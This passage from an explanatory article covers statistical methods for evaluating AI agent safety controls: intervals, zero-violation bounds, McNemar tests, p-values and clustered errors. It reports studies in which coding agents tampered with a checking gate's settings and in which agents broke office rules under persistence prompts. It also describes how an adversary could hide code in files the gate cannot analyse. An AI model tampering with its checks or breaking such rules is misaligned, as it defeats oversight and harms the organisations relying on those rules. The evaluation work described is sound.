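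The method treats the true reduction as a fixed number that is either between 0.4 and 11.6 points or not, so strictly we can't say it has a 95% probability of being in that range. Arawjo's post calls the distinction between 95% confidence and 95% probability pedantic and mostly irrelevant to practical decisions. That's often right, but the distinction matters when there are strong reasons to doubt an effect. If the "control" were an extra blank line at the end of the agent's instructions, and the study still gave an interval from 0.4 to 11.6, nobody should be 95% sure that the blank line prevents violations. It would be much more likely that this was one of the 50 intervals that miss the true reduction.

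If another team repeats the study at the same size, its estimate will fall inside the first team's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because the second estimate has its own random error. The interval also doesn't account for bias, such as a scorer missing half the violations in governed runs.

Values just inside the edges of the 95% interval are hardly more plausible than values just outside them, and values near the middle fit the data much better than either. The edges also depend on the chosen confidence level. A 99% interval for the same data runs from −1.3 to 13.3 points and includes zero.

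A Bayesian credible interval does give a probability for the true value, but it requires another assumption, called a prior, about how likely each possible violation rate is before researchers see any data. They then use the data to update the prior. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After x violations in n runs, the updated beliefs follow a curve called Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and the middle 95% of that curve is the credible interval. For the governed agent, the curve is Beta(13, 189) and the interval is about 3.5% to 10.2%.

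Researchers can draw thousands of pairs of rates, one rate from each condition's curve, and count how often the governed rate is lower. In the example, it is lower in about 98% of the pairs. A Bayesian can therefore say there is about a 98% chance that the underlying rate is lower with governance, given the prior and assuming the data are sound.

The 98% figure depends on the prior, though. Two independent flat priors imply an 81% chance, before any tasks are run, that the two conditions differ by more than 10 percentage points. Someone who expects most controls to have little effect would want a more sceptical prior, and would end up less sure. Bowyer and colleagues prefer flat priors because a more specific one can be arbitrary and bias the result. When they simulated systems whose true rates fell in a narrow range, the flat prior made the intervals too wide, but this problem shrank fairly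 quickly as the amount of data grew.

### Overlapping bars

Overlapping error bars do not rule out a real difference between two conditions, though many readers assume they do. The 95% intervals in the table above overlap between 7.5% and 9.3%. The Wilson intervals, a more accurate kind described below, also overlap, running from 8.2% to 17.2% without the control and from 3.5% to 10.2% with it. Yet the interval for the difference, 0.4 to 11.6 points, excludes zero.

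The reason is that the two comparisons set different hurdles. Two bars of the ordinary kind separate only if the gap between the rates is larger than half the length of one bar plus half the length of the other:

gap needed for separate bars = 1.96 × (2.30 + 1.68) = 7.8 points

gap needed to exclude zero = 1.96 × √(2.30² + 1.68²) = 5.6 points

The first threshold is higher because it allows for both rates being wrong by the full amount in opposite directions, which would be unlikely. The observed gap of 6 points lies between the two thresholds.

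When two 95% confidence intervals of equal length just touch, the difference between the two estimates is 2.77 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 0.6% of the time, according to Arawjo's post, so the difference can still be significant at the usual 5% level when the intervals overlap slightly.

Bars of one standard error mislead in the other direction, by making a difference look more secure than it is. In the example they run from 9.7% to 14.3% and from 4.3% to 7.7%, with a clear space between them. If two such bars just touched, chance alone would produce a difference that large between the estimates about 16% of the time. The same data can therefore seem to show no difference or an obvious one, depending on which bars the chart uses.

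For independent samples, if either condition's 95% bar reaches the other condition's estimate, the interval for the difference will include zero. Reporting the difference with its own interval, as Miller recommends, is much better than relying on this shortcut, because the difference is what readers want to know.

### Small samples

The ± 1.96 formula is unreliable when violations are few, because the bell curve is a poor approximation and the standard error is estimated from the same handful of runs as the violation rate. Suppose the true violation rate is 6% and a team tests 20 tasks. The team has a 29% chance of seeing no violations, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. If the team sees one violation, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative rates. Across all possible results, the "95%" interval contains the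 true rate only about 70% of the time.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids most of this. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method instead tries each possible true rate p, calculates the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Writing r for the observed rate and z for 1.96, the values it keeps are those for which:

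|r − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

Wilson interval = [r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This interval is centred on the rate we would get by adding about four imaginary runs to the data, half of them with violations. With one violation in 20 tasks, the interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6%. In the example with 200 tasks per condition, it differs from the usual interval by less than a percentage point at either end.

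Bowyer and colleagues measured how often different intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each one they generated 200 artificial data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how many intervals contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval did badly in small samples, and even with 100 questions it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size. The Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

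The figure of 92.5% is an average over success rates from 0 to 1, and the usual formula is at its worst near the ends of that range, where most violation rates are. Arawjo tested 12 success rates between 2% and 98%, of which seven were within 10 points of 0% or 100%. The shares of intervals that contained the truth were lower:

| Tasks | Usual formula | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
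| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

The bootstrap is a popular method in which researchers draw new samples from their data, with repeats allowed, calculate the rate in each, and take the middle 95% of the results. It has the same problem as the usual formula when the data contain no violations, because the new samples won't contain any either. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

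Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, where the shortfall was milder. The usual formula's intervals contained the true value 84.9% of the time with 15 tasks and 94.9% with 100. But the artificial data are probably a better guide for rare violations, because they include more extreme rates.

The two papers agree that the Wilson interval is a good choice for a single rate. They disagree about which method to use when two systems attempt the same tasks and each result is a pass or a fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that allows for the pairing. Arawjo prefers Bonett and Price's adjusted version of the usual formula, arguing that it is faster and has a better worst case. In the least favourable setting Arawjo tried, the Bonett-Price interval contained the true difference 91.7% of the time, against 89.0% for the Bayesian interval. That gap is small compared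 with the gap to the bootstrap, whose worst case was 1%. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 tasks, which may be a stronger reason to prefer Bonett and Price.

For two independent samples, Bowyer and colleagues again recommend a Bayesian interval. They acknowledge that Newcombe's method from 1998 also improves on the usual formula, but consider it harder to implement. It combines the two Wilson intervals. If these run from L₁ to U₁ around the higher rate r₁, and from L₂ to U₂ around the lower rate r₂, then:

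lower end = (r₁ − r₂) − √((r₁ − L₁)² + (U₂ − r₂)²)

upper end = (r₁ − r₂) + √((U₁ − r₁)² + (r₂ − L₂)²)

In the invented example this gives 0.3 to 11.8 points, almost the same as before. In smaller studies the choice of method can decide whether the interval includes zero. *PresenceBench* recorded 6 safety failures in 72 cases under what it calls the correct policy and 1 in 72 with the unmodified set-up, so the failure rate was 6.9 points higher under the policy. Newcombe's method gives an interval from −0.6 to 15.7 points, which includes zero, while the usual formula gives 0.01 to 13.9, which just excludes it. *PresenceBench* sensibly treats the difference as a hypothesis for later work and doesn't claim that the policy makes models less safe.

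Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula when there are thousands of questions, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how many are enough, and that the better methods take almost no extra effort. In safety work, the number of violations matters as well as the number of tasks, so a study with 1,000 tasks and two violations is still a small-sample study.

### Zero observed violations

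The usual formula for the standard error fails when a control eliminates every violation in a test. An observed rate of zero gives a standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and the control looks certain to be perfect. The usual interval for the risk ratio can't be calculated either, because it uses the logarithm of the ratio, and zero has no logarithm. Newcombe's method still gives a usable interval for the difference between the conditions. If the governed agent in the example had committed no violations in 200 tasks, this method would put the reduction between 7.8 and 17.2 percentage points.

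For the governed rate itself, we can ask how high it could be without making a clean record too surprising. If each run has probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common choice is to rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate left is the one for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact upper bound, but people can approximate it in their heads. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

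| Runs without a violation | Rule of three | Exact bound | Upper end of the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.99% | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.13% |

The Wilson figures are higher mainly because an ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the other two columns allow the full 5% at the upper end. Either convention is fine if researchers say which one they used.

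Yang and Li (2026), in *BTAE*, built a gate that checks the work of coding agents and refuses it if, for example, the test results are out of date or the agent has changed files outside its task. The gate wrongly refused none of 60 valid pieces of work, and the paper gives a 95% Wilson interval from 0% to 6.02%. Even a gate that wrongly refused one in 30 valid pieces of work on average would make no errors in a test of this size about 13% of the time.

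The bound can be high even when a paper reports zero violations. Abdullah X's detailed written rule produced no violations in 384 episodes, for a bound of 0.8%. But those episodes came from 96 scenarios, and if each scenario counts as one observation, the bound is 3.1%. Qin and colleagues saw forbidden proposals fall from 34% to zero on seven new tasks. The rule of three is too rough for n = 7, but if each task counts as one observation, the exact bound is 35%, so the result is compatible with no improvement.

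A test that finds no violations puts an upper limit on the violation rate but can't show that the rate is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when researchers sample a model's outputs and find nothing harmful, the lower limit of the exact interval is zero, and that raising it takes an enormous number of samples if harm is rare. By the rule of three, a team needs about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

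### When someone chooses the cases

These bounds apply only if future cases are drawn at random from the same population as the test cases. Yang and Li's 60 valid pieces of work were of a standard kind. When they tried 15 valid tasks in which the program loads a standard Python library only when it needs it, the gate refused all 15. Pooling the two groups would give a false refusal rate of 20%, well above the earlier interval's upper limit of 6.02%. Both rates are correct for the work they cover, and Yang and Li state that the zero rate holds only for standard work. A company whose programmers often load libraries this way would have much of its valid work refused.

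The same thing happened with work that the gate should have refused. Yang and Li tested 14 kinds of fault, with 40 trials of each. For 12 kinds, the gate accepted none of the 480 faulty submissions, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.63% on the acceptance rate. For the other two, it accepted 62 of 80, including all 40 involving non-Python files, which the gate can't analyse. The gate accepted 11.1% of all 560 submissions, but that figure depends on Yang and Li giving each kind of fault the same number of trials.

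An adversary won't keep to that mix. Someone who learns that the gate can't analyse JavaScript will put the forbidden code in a JavaScript file and get through every time. Even the gate's success on the 12 kinds of fault it caught depended partly on outside protection. In 80 of the 480 clean trials, the agent tampered with the gate's own settings or code. The gate caught these only because the set-up protected those files, and it accepted all 80 without that protection.

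Attackers can find such weaknesses by trial and error. Suppose a control fails on one input in 1,000. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, a team that tests 3,000 random inputs has a 5% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a clean record. An attacker who tries 3,000 random inputs therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it.

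## Hypothesis tests and p-values

Researchers use a hypothesis test to check how easily chance alone could have produced a difference as large as the one they saw. This is a narrower purpose than that of a confidence interval.

### The steps of a test

A test starts with a null hypothesis, usually that the control makes no difference. In the invented example, this means the agent has the same underlying violation rate in both conditions, and the gap between 24 violations and 12 is due to chance.

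The researchers then need a test statistic, a single number that measures how far the data are from what the null hypothesis predicts. For two rates, a common choice is the difference divided by its standard error. If the null hypothesis is true, all 400 runs share one violation rate, and the best estimate of it is 36 ÷ 400, or 9%. This gives:

standard error under the null hypothesis = √(0.09 × 0.91 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 2.86 percentage points

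z = 6 ÷ 2.86 = 2.10

If the null hypothesis were true and many teams repeated the study, their values of z would approximately follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. About 3.6% of the area under that curve lies at least 2.10 away from zero. This is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers compare the p-value with a threshold, almost always 0.05, and call the difference "statistically significant" if the p-value is lower. Here p = 0.036, so the difference is significant by this test, the pooled z-test.

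The 3.6% covers both ends of the curve, because a control could also increase violations. A one-sided test counts only the end where the control reduces violations, which halves the p-value to 0.018. That is fair only if the researchers chose a one-sided test before they saw the data, and few people who test safeguards would want to ignore an increase in violations.

### Evidence or a decision rule

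Researchers use p-values in two ways, which go back to a disagreement between statisticians in the 1920s and 1930s. *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?* (Perezgonzalez, 2015) sets out both procedures step by step.

Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as graded evidence. A p-value of 0.036 means that either something fairly unusual happened or the null hypothesis doesn't explain the data well, and a smaller p-value makes the second explanation more attractive. On this view, 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same result. Fisher at first recommended comparing results with a cut-off such as 0.05 but later preferred to report exact p-values, according to *Do undergraduate psychology statistics textbooks make connections to their underlying epistemological basis?* (2025). He also regarded a significant result as a reason to do more experiments.

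Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for choosing between two hypotheses that would limit mistakes in the long run. Researchers using their method decide on the smallest effect they care about and on two error rates before collecting data. Alpha is how often they are willing to reject a true null hypothesis, typically 5%. Beta is how often they are willing to miss an effect of the size they care about, at most 20%. These choices determine how many tasks they need. If the p-value falls below alpha, they act as if the control works. A p-value of 0.036 leads to the same decision as one of 0.0001. If the p-value doesn't fall below alpha, they act as if the control makes no worthwhile difference, provided the study had enough power, meaning a good chance of detecting the effect.

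Most researchers now mix Fisher's approach with Neyman and Pearson's. They adopt the 0.05 threshold without thinking about beta, then describe a p-value of 0.001 as "highly significant", which makes sense in Fisher's approach but not in Neyman and Pearson's. Perezgonzalez considers the mixture incoherent. Neyman and Pearson's decision rule suits repeated testing, as in factory quality control, so it might suit a company that screens a new governance control every week. Someone who runs one study of one control is closer to Fisher's situation.

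### Tests that fall on both sides of 0.05

The chi-square test is another way to compare two rates. It compares the observed counts with those that the null hypothesis predicts. With 36 violations in total, we would expect 18 violations and 182 compliant runs in each condition, and all four observed counts are 6 away from that:

chi-square = 6²/18 + 6²/18 + 6²/182 + 6²/182 = 4.40

This is the square of z, so the p-value is again 0.036. But violation counts are whole numbers, and a smooth curve only approximates their distribution. Yates's correction allows for this by shrinking each gap from 6 to 5.5, which lowers chi-square to 3.69 and raises the p-value to 0.055.

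Fisher's exact test takes the 36 violations as given and calculates, without using a curve, how often a random shuffle of the runs would put at least 24 of them in the same condition. Its "mid-p" version counts only half the probability of the observed split.

| Test (unpaired, two-sided) | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pooled z-test, or chi-square without correction | 0.036 |
| Fisher's exact test, mid-p version | 0.038 |
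| Fisher's exact test | 0.053 |
| Chi-square with Yates's correction | 0.055 |

All four tests are acceptable. The exact test guarantees that a control with no effect will look significant at most 5% of the time. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual rate is usually well below 5%, so the test also misses more real effects. Yates's correction behaves similarly. The other two tests come closer to 5% but sometimes slightly exceed it.

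A team that ran all four tests and reported only the lowest p-value would have a higher chance of a false positive than readers could tell from the paper. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* that when researchers choose what to present based on their results, readers must know this to interpret those results. The simplest safeguard is to name the test before seeing the data.

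None of the four is the right choice here, though, because none of them accounts for both conditions using the same 200 tasks.

### Using the pairs

The 182 tasks with the same outcome in both conditions provide no evidence about which condition is safer, so the test uses only the 18 tasks where the outcomes differ. Of these, 15 were safer with the control and 3 were safer without it. If the control makes no difference, each of the 18 is equally likely to favour either condition.

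McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 3. Eighteen tosses can come out in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, equally likely sequences. The number with three heads or fewer is:

1 + 18 + 153 + 816 = 988

A split of 3 to 15 would be just as extreme, so we double this:

p = 2 × 988 ÷ 262,144 = 0.0075

For the mid-p version, we count only half of the 816 sequences with exactly three heads, which gives 2 × 580 ÷ 262,144, or 0.0044.

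Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios in which the null hypothesis was true. The exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0%, when 5% was allowed. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, though it isn't guaranteed to stay within that limit in every case. The choice can matter even in a fairly large study. In a trial with 161 cancer patients, 16 responded fully to treatment only after an extra round of therapy and 6 only before it. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p version 0.035, so only the mid-p result is below 0.05. Fagerland and colleagues recommend never reporting the exact version. Arawjo also prefers mid-p, which detected real differences 33% of the time in simulations of small AI evaluations, compared with 28% for the exact test.

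Pairing also narrows the confidence interval. With b and c for the two kinds of disagreement and n for the number of tasks:

standard error of a paired difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n = √(18 − 12²/200) ÷ 200 = 2.08 percentage points

95% confidence interval = 6 ± 1.96 × 2.08 = 1.9 to 10.1 percentage points

The unpaired interval ran from 0.4 to 11.6. An unpaired study would need about 375 tasks per condition to match the precision of the paired study with 200 tasks.

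Pairing helps because some tasks are tempting in both conditions. In an unpaired comparison, one condition might get more of the tempting tasks by chance, and the standard error has to allow for that. In a paired comparison, both conditions get the same tasks, which removes this source of variation. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance by twice the covariance between the two scores, divided by the number of tasks. In the example, nine tasks have a violation in both conditions. If violations in the two conditions were unrelated, we would expect only one or two such tasks, and pairing would hardly help.

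The same two violation rates, 12% and 6%, are compatible with very different amounts of overlap:

| Tasks with a violation in both conditions | Only ungoverned | Only governed | McNemar's exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 23 | 11 | 0.058 |
| 9 | 15 | 3 | 0.0075 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |

Readers can't work out which row applies from the two rates alone. They need the four counts in the paired table or the result of every run, and a paper can publish either with almost no extra work.

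### Matched pairs in Unfinished-Bench

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, used matched pairs to study what they call persistence, which makes agents less safe. They gave agents office tasks that no agent could finish without breaking a rule, such as releasing a payment that still lacked a signature. In one condition, the agent could stop. In the persistence condition, software instructed the agent to finish the task and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

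Twelve models each attempted 194 tasks in both conditions with the rule in an internal document, and did the same with the rule in the user's instructions. This makes 24 comparisons. Persistence raised violations in 21 of them, and the exact McNemar test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 14. The mid-p version would have given p-values below 0.05 in the same 14.

The published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the disagreements:

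| Model and place of the rule | Violation rate without → with persistence | Violated only with persistence | Violated only without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, document | 66.0% → 80.9% | 32 | 3 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next, document | 6.2% → 13.9% | 20 | 5 | 0.0041 |
| gpt-oss-120b, user's instructions | 12.9% → 15.5% | 13 | 8 | 0.38 |

Gemma broke the rule in both conditions on 125 of its 194 tasks. Those tasks account for most of the violations in each condition but do not affect the p-value.

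Lee and colleagues also compared the two places where the rule could appear, which is closer to a test of a governance control. Without persistence, the average violation rate was 32.2% when the rule was in a document and 4.7% when the user stated it. Among the safer models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash broke the document rule on six tasks and never broke the user's, a split of 6 to 0 with a p-value of 0.031 on the exact test. Qwen 3.8 27B had a split of 4 to 0 and a p-value of 0.125. The exact test can't produce a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six disagreements, even if they all point the same way.

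In two of the results by type of risk, the test and the confidence interval lead to different conclusions about significance. For unauthorized transactions, when the user stated the rule, persistence raised violations by 2.4 points. The p-value is 0.021, but the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 6.5, which includes zero. The test treats 336 pairs as independent, although they come from 12 models run on the same 14 scenarios. The interval is safer to rely on because Lee and colleagues calculated it by resampling the scenarios.

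### Scores that are not yes or no

Some safety metrics are graded, such as a severity rating from 1 to 5 or the cost of the damage in dollars. If both conditions use the same tasks, researchers can start by subtracting one score from the other on each task. There are three common tests for these differences:

- The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. It works much like the z-test but uses a slightly wider curve, because the standard error is itself an estimate.
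- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, and then checks whether those that favour the control have higher ranks in total than chance would explain.
- The permutation test relies on the fact that if the control does nothing, the labels "governed" and "ungoverned" are interchangeable within each task. A computer swaps them at random thousands of times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. With yes-or-no scores, this amounts to McNemar's exact test.

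In Arawjo's simulations of small test sets, the permutation test, the Wilcoxon test and the t-test performed almost identically on continuous scores. On ratings from 1 to 5, the permutation test detected real differences 43% of the time, compared with 47% for Wilcoxon and 49% for the t-test. Arawjo recommends Wilcoxon for both kinds of score, partly because it doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve.

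That advice is reasonable for quality ratings, but the Wilcoxon test can mislead when rare disasters matter most. Suppose that, over 200 tasks, a control adds $1 to the cost of 150 and prevents a $10,000 loss on each of two others. The control saves about $99 per task on average, but the Wilcoxon test finds it significantly worse, because the test ranks the differences instead of using their full dollar values, and the 150 small increases outweigh the two large savings. The paired t-test, which tests the average difference, would rightly give an uncertain result here (p is about 0.16), since the saving comes from only two tasks.

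### What a p-value does not measure

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the control does nothing, so it can't be the probability that this assumption is true. People often make this mistake and read a p-value of 0.036 as a 3.6% chance that the control does nothing. If a lab tested 100 controls that had no effect, about five would have p-values below 0.05, even though the null hypothesis would be true for all of them.

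A p-value also does not give the size of an effect. If violations fell from 6.0% to 5.8% over 200,000 tasks in each condition, an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.007, roughly the same as McNemar's test gives for the halving in the example. If the 15-to-3 split had come from 2,000 tasks instead of 200, the p-value would still be 0.0075, but the control would have prevented 6 violations per 1,000 tasks instead of 60.

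A small p-value doesn't prove that the governance control caused the difference. Wasserstein and Lazar write that a small p-value casts doubt on the null hypothesis "or the underlying assumptions". One of those assumptions is that the scorer treats both conditions alike. Fisher held that a significance test supports a conclusion about a treatment only if the experiment was well designed, especially through random allocation.

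### The dispute over thresholds

The American Statistical Association issued its 2016 statement on p-values partly because the statistician George Cobb had pointed out that universities taught the 0.05 threshold because journals used it, and journals used it because universities had taught it. According to the statement, nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, and a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence on its own.

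In 2019, the editors of a special issue of the ASA's journal went further and concluded that researchers should stop using the term "statistically significant" entirely, as Berner and Amrhein (2022) recount in *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*. More than 800 people signed a similar appeal in *Nature*, *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019). Amrhein and his colleagues don't want to ban p-values, and they accept thresholds for specialized jobs such as quality control in manufacturing. They object to using a threshold to decide whether a result supports or refutes a scientific hypothesis.

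In *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance* (2019), an invitation to sign, they explained that their main target was "proofs of the null". The unpaired tests on the invented data show the problem. A team using the z-test would report that the control significantly reduced violations, while a team using Yates's correction on the same data would report no significant effect. Many readers would take the second result to mean that the control doesn't work, even though violations had halved.

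The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2019) defends thresholds in a reply to the *Nature* article. She argues that tests limit how often researchers mistakenly report an effect or miss a real one, and that any substitute must be shown to do the same. Power, for example, has no meaning without a threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis. She agrees, however, that a crude verdict of "significant or not" is inadequate.

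The president of the American Statistical Association (ASA) also set up a task force, in part because people might mistake the 2019 editorial for official policy. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021) calls p-values and significance tests "important tools that should not be abandoned" if people apply and interpret them properly. It also describes thresholds as helpful "when actions are required".

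A paper about a governance control can report the exact p-value and confidence interval and leave out the word "significant" without losing anything. A company deciding whether to install the control does need a decision rule, and it should set that rule in advance, especially if the people running the test also built the control. But the same 0.05 threshold doesn't suit every control. Weak evidence is enough to adopt a one-line instruction that has no drawbacks and may halve violations, while a gate that blocks a fifth of the agent's legitimate work needs much stronger evidence.

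### The Bayesian alternative

The Bayesian calculation with flat priors and no pairing gave about a 98% chance that the governed rate is lower. This is close to 1 minus the one-sided p-value of 0.018, which partly explains why people confuse the two. If we use the pairing and treat every possible share of disagreements in the control's favour as equally likely beforehand, the probability rises to 99.8%.

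Both figures use priors that give zero probability to the control having no effect at all. A sceptic who thinks this quite likely can use a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If the control does nothing, the chance of a 15-to-3 split is 816 ÷ 262,144, or 0.31%. If every share is equally likely, all 19 possible splits of 18 disagreements have the same chance, 1/19 or 5.3%. The data are therefore about 17 times as probable under the second hypothesis.

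What follows depends on how plausible the control was to begin with:

| Probability beforehand that the control does nothing | Probability after seeing the data |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 35% |

The p-value is 0.0075 in both rows. Someone who gave the control a one-in-ten chance of having any effect before the test should still put the chance that it has none at about a third.

Some Bayesians would retire significance thresholds but keep hypothesis tests, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Throwing out the Hypothesis-Testing Baby with the Statistically-Significant Bathwater* argues for this position. A weakness of the Bayes factor is that it depends on what the rival hypothesis predicts. The Bayes factor of 17 assumes a rival hypothesis that treats every share as equally likely, including shares where the control makes nearly all disagreements go the wrong way. A rival hypothesis that allows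 only for improvement would have predicted the 15-to-3 split almost twice as well, raising the Bayes factor to about 34.

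## How many independent observations there are

The paired interval of 1.9 to 10.1 points and McNemar's p-value of 0.0075 both assume that the 200 tasks in the invented example are independent. Suppose the researchers wrote only 40 tasks by hand and made five variants of each by changing names, dates and amounts. If the control stops the agent from emailing a salary file to a supplier called Acme, it will probably also stop the agent when the supplier is called Apex. The second success adds little evidence, but the formulas give it the same weight as the first.

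Copying data is the extreme case of this problem. If a team pasted its 200 results into a spreadsheet five times, it would have 1,000 rows and its standard error would shrink by more than half, but it would have no new information.

### Clusters and the design effect

A cluster is a group of observations that resemble one another, such as the five variants of one template. The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how similar they are. It is 0 when two results from the same cluster are no more alike than any other two, and 1 when results within a cluster are identical.

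If a single observation has variance σ², the total of m observations from one cluster has m variances of that size, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ways to pair one observation with another:

variance of a cluster's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent observations would give only mσ². The factor in brackets is therefore the amount by which clustering inflates the variance:

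design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. In a paired study, ρ is calculated from the differences between the conditions. A template that tempts the agent equally with and without the control adds little to ρ, because pairing removes that variation. ρ rises when the control works unusually well or badly on some templates.

Suppose ρ is 0.3 in the example. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the standard error rises from 2.08 to 2.08 × √2.2 = 3.08 points. The estimate is still a fall of 6 points, but its interval now just touches zero:

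| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent tasks | 95% interval for the reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 1.9 to 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 143 | 1.2 to 10.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 91 | 0.0 to 12.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 40 | −3.1 to 15.1 |

A small correlation can matter a lot when clusters are large. An LLM can write 100 variants of a task template at almost no cost, and with that many per template, a ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of about 6.

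### Clustered standard errors

Researchers don't need to know ρ, because they can calculate a clustered standard error directly from the results. Score each task 1 if only the ungoverned run violated, −1 if only the governed run did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.06, which is the 6-point fall. In words, the formula that Miller gives for paired results is:

clustered standard error = √(sum over clusters of (total deviation from the average within the cluster)²) ÷ number of tasks

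The clustered standard error formula adds up the tasks' deviations within each cluster and then squares the sum, whereas the ordinary formula squares each task's deviation separately. Deviations in the same direction within a cluster therefore make the clustered standard error larger.

The 18 tasks on which the conditions differed might, for instance, come from just ten templates:

| Net violations prevented across a template's five variants | Number of templates |
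|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 30 |
| −1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 |

An average of 0.06 per task is 0.3 per template. The template with a total of 4 is 3.7 above that, so it contributes 3.7², or 13.7, to the sum. The sum over all 40 templates is 38.4, so the standard error is √38.4 ÷ 200, or 3.1 points, about the same as with ρ = 0.3. Counting templates instead of tasks also raises the p-value. McNemar's test used the 15 tasks where the control helped and the 3 where it hurt, but the control helped on only eight templates and hurt on two. An exact test on that split gives a p-value of 0.11.

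Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translations of one maths problem | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

We would expect a standard error three times as large from a ninth of the data. MGSM is the closest to the invented example because its 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Its ratio of 1.88 implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. A ρ of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable guess for variants of a template, though MGSM's figure is for the scores of single models, and the correlation between paired differences could be lower.

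The bootstrap also has to account for clustering. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In the cluster bootstrap, researchers redraw whole clusters and keep everything inside them. In the hierarchical bootstrap, they also redraw the observations within each chosen cluster, which gives more cautious intervals. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that, for agents that operate computers, redrawing only individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty because it ignores how much scenarios differ in difficulty.

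### More runs or more tasks

Repeated runs of the same task also form a cluster. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each, with a different chance of success on every task. It succeeded in 48% of the 400 runs. The standard error of that figure depends on how one treats the runs:

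| What counts as random | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Only the variation between runs of the same task | 2.0 |
| All 400 runs, treated as independent | 2.5 |
| The choice of tasks as well as the runs | 7.3 |

The top row is right for a claim about these 20 tasks, and the bottom row for a claim about the wider population of tasks. The middle row is the easiest to calculate but is wrong for both. When Milletarì and Kundu extended the simulation to 100 runs per task, the middle figure kept shrinking as if tasks had been added, but there were still only 20.

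Miller's formula for the variance of an average score extends to n tasks with T runs of each:

variance of the average = variance between tasks ÷ n + variance within a task ÷ (n × T)

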